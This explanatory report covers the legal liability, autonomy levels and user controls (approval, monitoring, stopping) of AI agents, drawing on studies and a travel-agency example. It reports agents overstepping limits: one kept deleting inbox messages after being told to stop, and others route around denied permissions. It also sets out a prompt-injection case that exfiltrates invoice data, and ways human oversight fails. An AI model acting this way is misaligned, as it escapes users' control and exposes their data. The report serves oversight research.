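These clauses settle only which company ultimately pays, and they don't take away Anna Berg's own claim. An older version of HubSpot's privacy policy, on its *Talk legal to me* page, describes HubSpot as a data processor working under its customers' direction and the customers as data controllers. If GDPR applies, Article 82 gives her a right to compensation from a controller or processor for damage caused by an infringement. The article covers her case without mentioning AI, and it may help her more than anything in the agent's Index entry.

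HubSpot's published safety information would not help her much. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze uses PurpleLlama, a set of protective tools from Meta, and that a firm called PacketLabs had tried to break into the system, but they found no method or results for that test. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page lists 14 agents and assigns each of them the same three items: the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and two lists from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The agent that suggests blog topics has the same three items as the one that contacts sales prospects, and there are no test results for either.

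That page also casts some doubt on one of the Index's more favourable judgements. Staufer and colleagues argue that Breeze mostly acts on internal databases and company tools, which creates a "natural sandbox" that limits how much it can harm outsiders. But HubSpot advertises one agent that resolves customers' support tickets and another that carries out personalised outreach. Both deal with people outside the business, as the agency's agent does.

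The Index also lists Breeze among four agents with no documented way to stop them. According to HubSpot's *Product Specific Terms*, agents that use credits pause when the credits run out, when spending reaches a limit set by the customer, or when the customer pauses them manually. HubSpot may have added these terms after the Index's cutoff date, or the annotators may have searched the product documentation and missed the controls described in the billing terms.

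### Which laws apply

Legislators wrote few of the current rules with agents in mind. The table covers the main rules that already apply or have a fixed start date, and two voluntary frameworks.

| Rule | Whom it addresses | Agent or model? | Index field that could show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models | Model | Safety framework, in part |
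| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact with people | Agent | Identification to humans |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers | Agent, for certain uses | User approval; execution monitoring |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, and importers in some cases | Agent, as software | None, though the legal entity identifies a defendant |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Model | Safety framework |
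| California AB 316 | Defendants who developed, modified or used AI | Agent | None, though the legal entity identifies a defendant |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Model | Safety framework |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Employers | Agent, in employment decisions | None |
| IMDA framework (voluntary) | Organisations that deploy agents | Agent | Several, but only for the product |
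| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Any organisation | Any AI system | Compliance with standards |

#### The European Union

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and others for AI systems. It has no separate category for agents, which are systems built on models.

The rules for models have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties, including safety evaluations and reports of serious incidents, for the models with the greatest potential impact.

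In the passport case, Article 53 would entitle HubSpot to information about the model's capabilities and limits. The travel agency and Anna Berg would be entitled only to the published summary of training data, which would not explain why the agent confused two customers. Most of the information Article 53 requires is not in the public documents that the Index covers, so a model provider could fully comply and still leave the Index's safety fields almost empty.

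Article 50 does apply to the agent. The provider of a system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty started in August 2026. The Index describes products as of December 2025, so if that edition's field for identification to humans is empty, that is not evidence of a breach. The duty is to inform people, so it does not require an agent to identify itself to a website's server.

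It is less clear who has to comply when a business builds its own agent on another company's platform. The Act defines a provider partly by whose name is on the system. If the travel agency presents the agent to customers as its own, either HubSpot or the agency might plausibly be the provider. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the businesses that use them.

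The AI Act's high-risk rules would come closest to regulating autonomy. They require logs and effective human oversight for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit. A general-purpose agent is not normally classed as high-risk, but under Article 25 a business that repurposes one to screen job applicants can take on the provider's duties. These rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU's Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, an empty entry for user approval or execution monitoring does not suggest a breach of the AI Act, even for an agent used in hiring.

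The new Product Liability Directive may matter more to people who have been harmed. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, an importer or authorised representative may be liable too. That would partly solve the problem of the distant American company. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data, not purely financial losses, so the buyer of the plane ticket would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

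#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The Index's safety-framework field could provide evidence of compliance with the first requirement. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

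Neither law does much to help the victim of an ordinary mistake. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both laws regulate the model's developer, so a company that builds a very autonomous agent on someone else's model can fall outside both.

Another California law, AB 316, is more relevant to agents. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the most obvious defense for both HubSpot and the travel agency. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm or that somebody else was more at fault, so AB 316 doesn't settle how they should divide the loss.

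Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions, and has required them to notify workers and applicants that they use it. These duties fall on employers regardless of which agent they bought, so even a complete Index entry for a product would not show whether an employer had complied.

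#### Guidance for agents

IMDA's framework is unusual because it addresses agents directly. Singapore launched it in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May and June after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, it applies to organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, including those that buy them from others. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

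Deployers should give users enough information to hold them accountable, according to the framework. The framework also recommends that an agent have no greater permissions than the person who authorised it, and that the organisation clearly record such delegations. At the travel agency, that record might show which employee gave the agent access to passport numbers. It would help Anna Berg establish who made that decision, though IMDA does not tell the agency how to compensate her.

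NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary, but it dates from 2023 and covers AI systems in general. Organisations that follow it are expected to govern, map, measure and manage their risks, but they decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST does not certify anyone, so a company that lists the framework in the compliance field is only claiming to follow it. NIST's more specific work on agents has been largely technical, such as a January 2025 post on testing whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent.

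Data protection authorities have also started to publish guidance on agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports a note from the French authority, CNIL, and commentary from its British and Spanish counterparts. These regulators enforce laws that already bind both the agency and HubSpot when an agent handles personal data. The Index's compliance field lists GDPR for some products, but this is the developer's own claim, and it would not show whether the agency had configured its agent lawfully.

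## How is an agent's autonomy measured?

An agent's autonomy is what it does without asking, which is distinct from its capability, or what it can do. The travel agency's agent sent out another customer's passport number because nobody had to approve the email first. An approval step would have reduced the agent's autonomy without changing its model, its customer records or its ability to write the email.

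### Autonomy and capability

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy more or less independently of its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, while an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day has a lot, even if its only tool is a calculator.

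METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a measure of capability that people often mistake for a measure of autonomy. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that this figure is how long the task would take a person, which can differ greatly from how long the model runs. The estimate therefore doesn't show that Claude can work unsupervised for five hours. METR's tests also have no user for the model to consult and no real-world consequences, so they can't measure how often an agent would ask for permission in a real product.

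*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers graded autonomy by whether a system could complete tasks that take people minutes, hours, days or months. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead uses task length as a rough measure of goal complexity, which it keeps separate from autonomy. That seems the better use of task length, because a model's ability to finish long tasks doesn't determine how often it asks for human input. A model that can finish a five-hour job may still stop to ask 20 questions. In practice, though, ability and autonomy affect each other, since few people will leave an agent alone with work it usually gets wrong.

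### One task at five levels

Feng and colleagues base their five levels on the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on capability, they use the same agent at every level. It runs on a model that can operate a computer, and it can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

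At L1, the user is the operator, who makes the plan and does most of the work. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request, and offers code completions when the user starts to analyse a dataset. Apart from making suggestions, it acts only when the user asks it to or accepts a suggestion.

At L2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. The user and agent work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. When the agent hits a paywall, it reports this and the user decides to skip the article.

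At L3, the agent leads and the user is a consultant. The agent asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and request changes to the plan or the work, but may have no way to take over.

At L4, the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without seeking feedback, chooses its own sources and datasets, and turns to the user only for things like passwords or sign-off. Before writing a report, for example, it proposes a casual document with bullet points and asks for confirmation, whereas an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

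At L5, the user is an observer. The agent searches, analyses, writes and polishes until the report is finished. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but can't influence the work in any other way.

Feng and colleagues also specify the controls that each level needs, with examples from June 2025:

| Level | Necessary controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | User plans; agent acts only on request or with approval | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
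| L2 | User and agent can hand over control; both can see progress | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4 | Approval of consequential actions; user can set the conditions for it | Manus, Devin |
| L5 | Emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The "user" can be another AI agent, so an L1 agent might take all its instructions from an L5 agent, with no person operating either. A level describes the relationship between one agent and its user, so a system with several agents needs several ratings.

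Feng and colleagues propose assigning levels by experiment, through an "assisted evaluation". An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is L5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals, then feedback, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The kind of help it needed determines its level. This is only a sketch of a method, and the level it assigns depends partly on the agent's capability. An agent that never asks for anything but works badly would fail the first round, and the evaluator would then look for a level below L5, even though the agent's user can only watch.

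An agent with a low autonomy level can also be unsafe. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money on its own with an L4 agent that needs its user's approval to do so. The risks are similar if the user can approve with one click, yet a safety framework might treat only the L5 agent as having crossed a risk threshold.

### Other scales

Such scales are much older than today's agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea machines. The framework adopts Feng and colleagues' levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

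Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the car industry's levels of automated driving. They use "principal" for the person or system that directs the agent.

| Level | What the system does alone | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 No autonomy | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1 Restricted | A single task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2 Partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged and ready to take control |
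| A.3 Intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the system in other circumstances |
| A.5 Full | All tasks | Nothing |

These levels depend partly on how much of the work the system can do, so they are closer to a measure of capability than Feng and colleagues' levels are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3. They also rate goal complexity, generality and efficacy, which is how much an agent can affect its surroundings, and these ratings can separate systems that have the same autonomy level. AlphaGo is at level 1 for efficacy because it can only affect a game of Go, while Claude is at level 3. A Waymo self-driving car is at level 4 for both autonomy and efficacy.

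The two scales don't match exactly. Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to L2 and use it as the minimum for inclusion in the Index. But a system at A.3 does most of the work and asks for input on critical decisions, which sounds more like L3 than L2, where the user might do half the work. Read literally, A.3 is a stricter requirement than L2.

The labels can also mislead, because "consultant" refers to the AI in one scale and the user in another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", a system that waits for a person to call on it, and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". Feng and colleagues' scale, which the Index uses, labels the user's role instead, so its consultant is a person who waits for the agent to ask.

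### The levels in the 2025 Index

Staufer and colleagues put chat agents at autonomy levels L1 to L3, because products such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. They put browser agents at L4 to L5, because a user who gives Comet or Browser Use a task has little opportunity to steer the agent until it finishes.

While an employee designs an enterprise agent, the platform works at autonomy levels L1 to L2, and eight of the 13 platforms offer AI assistance with the design. Once the agent is running, it often works at L3 to L5. On six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n, an event such as a new email can start the agent, which then completes the task without human involvement.

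Individual products don't always fit these ranges. The chat agents Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent are rated L1 to L4 and L2 to L4, and Staufer and colleagues name only three of the 12 chat products in support of L1 to L3. They rate Breeze at L1 to L3 during design, not L1 to L2. The finding that users can't intervene while a browser agent performs a task is based on two of the five products. ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon have a "watch mode" for overseeing critical actions, so their users seem to have a somewhat larger role.

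A product has a range of autonomy levels because the user's role depends on the mode, the settings and the task. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at L1 and "deep research", in which the agent searches and writes at length, at L3 to L5. One product can offer both. They warn that people may not anticipate which requests will trigger real-world actions. For example, someone who has only asked ChatGPT Agent questions might be surprised when it starts filling a shopping basket.

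The inclusion rule also raises the Index's autonomy figures. A product must reach L2 at its most autonomous to be included, which excludes products that only work at L1, such as an assistant that completes a line of code on request. There may be many such products, but the Index doesn't count them. The entries for builder platforms are upper limits, which raises the figures further.

According to the home page of the index that Casper and colleagues founded, autonomy levels are rising as companies release more agents. This may well be true, but the Index can't establish it. Feng and colleagues published their levels in June 2025, four months after the first edition, so there are no earlier ratings to compare. The home page also gives a count of 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" but doesn't define "frontier".

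Agents that start in response to events are hard to place on the scale because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. When Anna Berg's email starts the travel agency's agent, she has arguably made the request, but the agency set the rules and can switch the agent off. L5 describes the agency's position fairly well but not Berg's, since she can't even watch the agent.

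### Scoring the code

Cihon and colleagues assessed an agent's autonomy by inspecting its code. Because this doesn't require running the agent, it is inexpensive and can't trigger a harmful action. They developed the method for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and chose five attributes to assess. Two concern impact: which actions the agent can take and what environment it runs in. Three concern oversight: how the developer has arranged the interactions between agents, when the agents consult a human, and how well a person can see what they are doing.

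Each attribute has a lower, middle and higher level of autonomy. Human consultation is the easiest to find because AutoGen has a three-value setting for it. With "always", the agent seeks human input after every step. With "terminate", it carries on until it receives a command to stop, and with "never", it doesn't wait for a human.

Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and then agreed on a result for each. Eight applications could execute code, which permits almost any action. Seven had access to both the internet and the machine they ran on. Seven never consulted the user, and three had no limit in their code on how long the agents could keep interacting.

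Before settling on these results, the researchers agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement was highest for the arrangement of agents (0.67) and human consultation (0.65), followed by environment (0.60) and observability (0.47). It was only 0.30 for actions, which matters because an agent's possible actions largely determine how much damage it can do. The full set of actions is hard to identify because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen.

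The applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that involves a human, while the sub-agents that do the work run without one. Yet the researchers rated Dream Team as never consulting the user and GraphRAG as always doing so. There may be good reasons for this difference in the code, but the rating seems to depend heavily on which sub-agent one considers most important.

Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. Their three levels don't provide an answer. Feng and colleagues object more generally that code doesn't capture how users and agents interact. In practice, outsiders can score only code they can read, and 23 of the 30 products in the Index are fully closed source.

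### Usage records

Anthropic measured autonomy from records of real use in late 2025 and early 2026. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, the interface through which customers build software on Claude. It could examine these calls only one at a time, but it could follow entire sessions in Claude Code, its own product.

One way to measure an agent's autonomy is to time each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model takes shorter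 turns even if it asks no more questions.

The data on approvals are more direct. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Anthropic interprets the increase as trust building gradually. But the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months was a very heavy user and may have been more inclined to automate from the start.

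Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic thinks newcomers have little reason to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may instead be attempting harder tasks. Checks made in advance may not be careful, since users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to the Resilient Cyber newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion*.

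Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation. The agent may therefore still stop fairly often after a user turns on automatic approval.

Among the API tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude made these judgements, and manual checks showed that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement could be lower. On the other hand, some customers may review the agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see.

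Claude also scored groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Automated checks on whether a system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are useful mainly for comparison, but they support treating autonomy and risk separately.

These results come from one company's models, and software engineering accounts for nearly half the API tool calls. Anthropic uses the study to argue against rules that would require a human to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't easily check the private records behind it.

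### Surveys of builders

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. The 47-question online survey received 306 valid responses, and the main analysis used the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use. Sixty respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a human intervenes. The number was at most 10 for 68% of these agents and fewer than five for 47%.

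The interviews help explain the low numbers. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows. For example, an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It completes each task by itself but can't change their order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox. Teams said they limited autonomy to keep their agents reliable.

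This looks very different from the Index, where deployed enterprise agents reach L3 to L5. But Pan and colleagues mostly studied systems that organisations had built for themselves, while the Index covers products that anyone can buy. They also asked what the agents do in normal use, whereas the Index records the highest level of autonomy that a customer could readily set up.

Counting steps is also an imperfect measure, because it gives ten database searches the same weight as ten payments. A short sequence can also be fully autonomous. For example, the travel agency's agent needs only about three steps to leak a passport number.

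The sample is another reason for caution. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through a Berkeley summit, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, and every question was optional. Even if the 60 respondents were a random sample, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. They advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

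### Three answers for Claude Code

Claude Code appears in both the Index and Anthropic's usage data, so readers can compare its documented maximum autonomy, its default setting and its observed use.

| Measure | Claude Code | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Documented maximum | L4, with automatic approval on | How much could a user let it do alone? |
| Default setting | Asks before every file write and command | How much does it do alone if the user changes nothing? |
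| Observed use | Full automatic approval about 20% of the time for new users, over 40% for experienced ones | How much do people actually let it do alone? |

A company deciding whether to allow Claude Code on its computers should start with the agent's maximum autonomy, because an employee may switch the approvals off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* confirms that users can skip all permission checks, although Anthropic advises against doing so outside isolated environments. The Index is a good source for an agent's maximum autonomy.

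The default matters most for judging the developer's choices and predicting what a beginner will experience. Claude Code's default is close to the bottom of the scale for approvals, though the agent still does more of the planning than an L1 agent would. The Index's range of L1 to L4 doesn't show where in that range a new user starts.

Observed use is the best guide to how much unsupervised work agents actually do, but it can't be learned from the Index or the default setting, and usually only the developer has the records. Usage figures are also averages, so they don't show what any particular user does.

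The three answers can also change independently. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call for potentially destructive actions, and the user approves far fewer calls. If a developer made such a mode the default, beginners would immediately get a much more autonomous agent, even though the model and the documented maximum had not changed.

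## What can users approve, watch and stop?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Users who had already set a different default could keep it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with tests in which the classifier blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did.

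The 2025 Index describes the older default. Approval is one of three kinds of autonomy control that it covers, along with monitoring and stopping. Staufer and colleagues give these counts as of 31 December 2025:

| Control | What the documentation describes | Products (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Command-line agents that ask before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands | 3 |
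| Approval | Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments | 4 |
| Monitoring | A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| Monitoring | Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Monitoring | Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| Stopping | A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Stopping | Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop it | 4 |

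These counts need not add up to 30, because a product with both a watch mode and a stop button can appear in several rows. The approval rows cover only command-line and browser agents, so they omit HubSpot's Breeze, where actions need approval by default. The two kinds of trace account for 16 products, and for many enterprise agents the researchers could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. The stopping rows do not account for six products. The counts therefore do not show that 23 products never ask for approval or that ten cannot be stopped.

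### Approval

A full description of an approval control would specify which actions need approval, whether the user approves them once or every time, and whether the user can later withdraw approval.

Permission can cover a much wider range of actions than it appears to. A Claude Code user who is tired of prompts can write a rule that allows every Python command. Anthropic considers this practically equivalent to allowing any command, because a Python program can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an example of the same problem with a single approval. A user who approves a prompt to run a routine-looking setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

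Products also differ in how long an approval lasts. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex distinguish one-off approvals from broader permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. The study found that agents look for another way to proceed when a user denies a permission request. This is often useful, but a user who objected to the whole idea may have refused only one way of doing it.

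Withdrawing an approval can be hard. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Once Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had permission to read or delete files in a folder, they found no way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, the only ways to remove it permanently were to change the operating system's settings, where available, or uninstall the app.

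They also found that a setting's name can mislead. The Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it once drafted an email without asking, apparently because an automatic reviewer had inferred permission from the user's request. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect a prompt.

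### Monitoring

For monitoring, it matters whether the user can watch the agent live or only review its work afterwards, and whether the record is a full trace or a summary. Live monitoring lets a person intervene, but only if they are watching. If the travel agency's agent works overnight, a log may help explain to Anna Berg how another customer's passport number reached her, but nobody will read it in time to stop the email. Twelve products in the Index provide no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a usage limit.

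A full trace of an agent's work can be too long to read, and a summary can leave out mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft browser agent that displays its plan, its actions and screenshots. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer.

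The trace can also be wrong. One participant ordered a pizza with two extras and believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket in the browser contained only two.

The researchers then tried shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. These figures are rough because the two groups of tasks differed. Participants who missed an error often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the last study, an improved display helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident the agent was right.

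Reviewing finished work has similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

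Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8). Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they saw how their earlier solutions turned out. Feedback may therefore help, but users do not normally get any when an agent's mistake goes undetected.

### Stopping

A stop control might halt one run, every run of one agent, or everything on the platform. Staufer and colleagues found that some enterprise platforms only let customers stop all their agents or withdraw an agent from use. If one reply went wrong at the travel agency, staff might hesitate to use such a control because it could stop replies to every customer.

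The four products with no documented way to stop them are Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Users may still be able to stop them. HubSpot's billing terms now describe a manual pause, and Alibaba and n8n publish their agent frameworks' code, so people who run these agents on their own machines can presumably end the program. But ending a program abruptly may leave a job half done, and an employee in a hurry may not know how to do it.

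Typing "stop" into the chat is less dependable than using a stop control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A typed instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a stop control in the scaffolding can prevent the next tool call whatever the model outputs.

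Neither kind of stop reverses what the agent has already done. If the travel agency stops its agent after the email to Anna Berg, that protects later customers, but the passport number has already been sent. File edits are easy to reverse if earlier versions were saved, but if the agent buys a non-refundable ticket, compensation may be the only remedy. A full description would specify which actions the user can undo and how.

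*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents on AI agents, including 46 research papers. It found clear accounts of traces or monitoring in 37, of checkpoints before consequential actions in 6, and of recovery or rollback in 2. One person did most of the coding, and the documents are not a representative sample of products, so these numbers don't measure how many agents have such controls. But they do suggest that developers and researchers more readily explain how to track an agent's actions than how to reverse or recover from them.

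### ChatGPT Agent and Comet

ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet can both spend a user's money. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive operations such as checkout, while Comet proceeds autonomously once the user has started it. If either agent misunderstood a request for cheesecake supplies and found a flight to Japan, ChatGPT Agent should ask before paying, but Comet might buy the ticket without asking.

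The Index's figures for browser agents are hard to reconcile with this account of Comet. If Comet and Browser Use never involve the user during a task, only three of the five browser agents could ask the user before making a payment, but the paper counts four. Either one product is counted in both groups or the four include a chat product, such as ChatGPT Agent, that also operates a browser.

More recent evidence casts doubt on the description of ChatGPT Agent. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, and concluded that users could not approve or deny its actions. The agent accessed Gmail freely. But in ordinary chat, ChatGPT required explicit approval for every action that had a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance.

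OpenAI may have changed the product after December 2025, but the two accounts could also both be accurate. Michael and Roesner looked for permissions that a user can set, and an agent without such settings can still ask for confirmation at checkout. Their example is access to Gmail, not a purchase. Until someone tests both kinds of action on the same version, users can't assume that an agent that asks for approval at checkout will also ask before opening their email.

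Michael and Roesner did not test Comet, so their study does not update the Index's account of it. Perplexity may have added approvals since December 2025, so anyone choosing between the two products would need to check the current settings of both.

### Do people notice bad requests?

An approval prompt protects a user only if the user refuses the right requests. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then cause the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, an attack called prompt injection. The agent asks to send the file to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are allowed, so an approval prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

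*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of request with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% when a display reorganised the same information and stated the combined consequence.

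The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The evidence that more information helps is stronger, but it also slowed people down. The median decision took 33 seconds with the final display, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

In Yan's study, people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved the unrequested ones 40.3% of the time.

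That figure depends partly on what counts as a mistake. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. That is still fairly high for actions that included spending money and permanently deleting a file, although no real money or files were at risk.

Anthropic ran the largest test, with 1,053 paid testers in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring, and only 143 refused the command.

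| Study | People | Bad requests each person could see | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session | 86.4% |

People were worst at catching bad requests where those requests were rarest. The tasks differ too much to establish that rarity was the reason, but it plausibly was, since someone who has just refused two suspicious requests will probably look harder at the third. Most requests in real sessions are harmless, so bad ones are probably rare there too, as they were in Anthropic's test. However, the testers were not protecting their own projects and may have had less reason to be careful.

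### Fatigue

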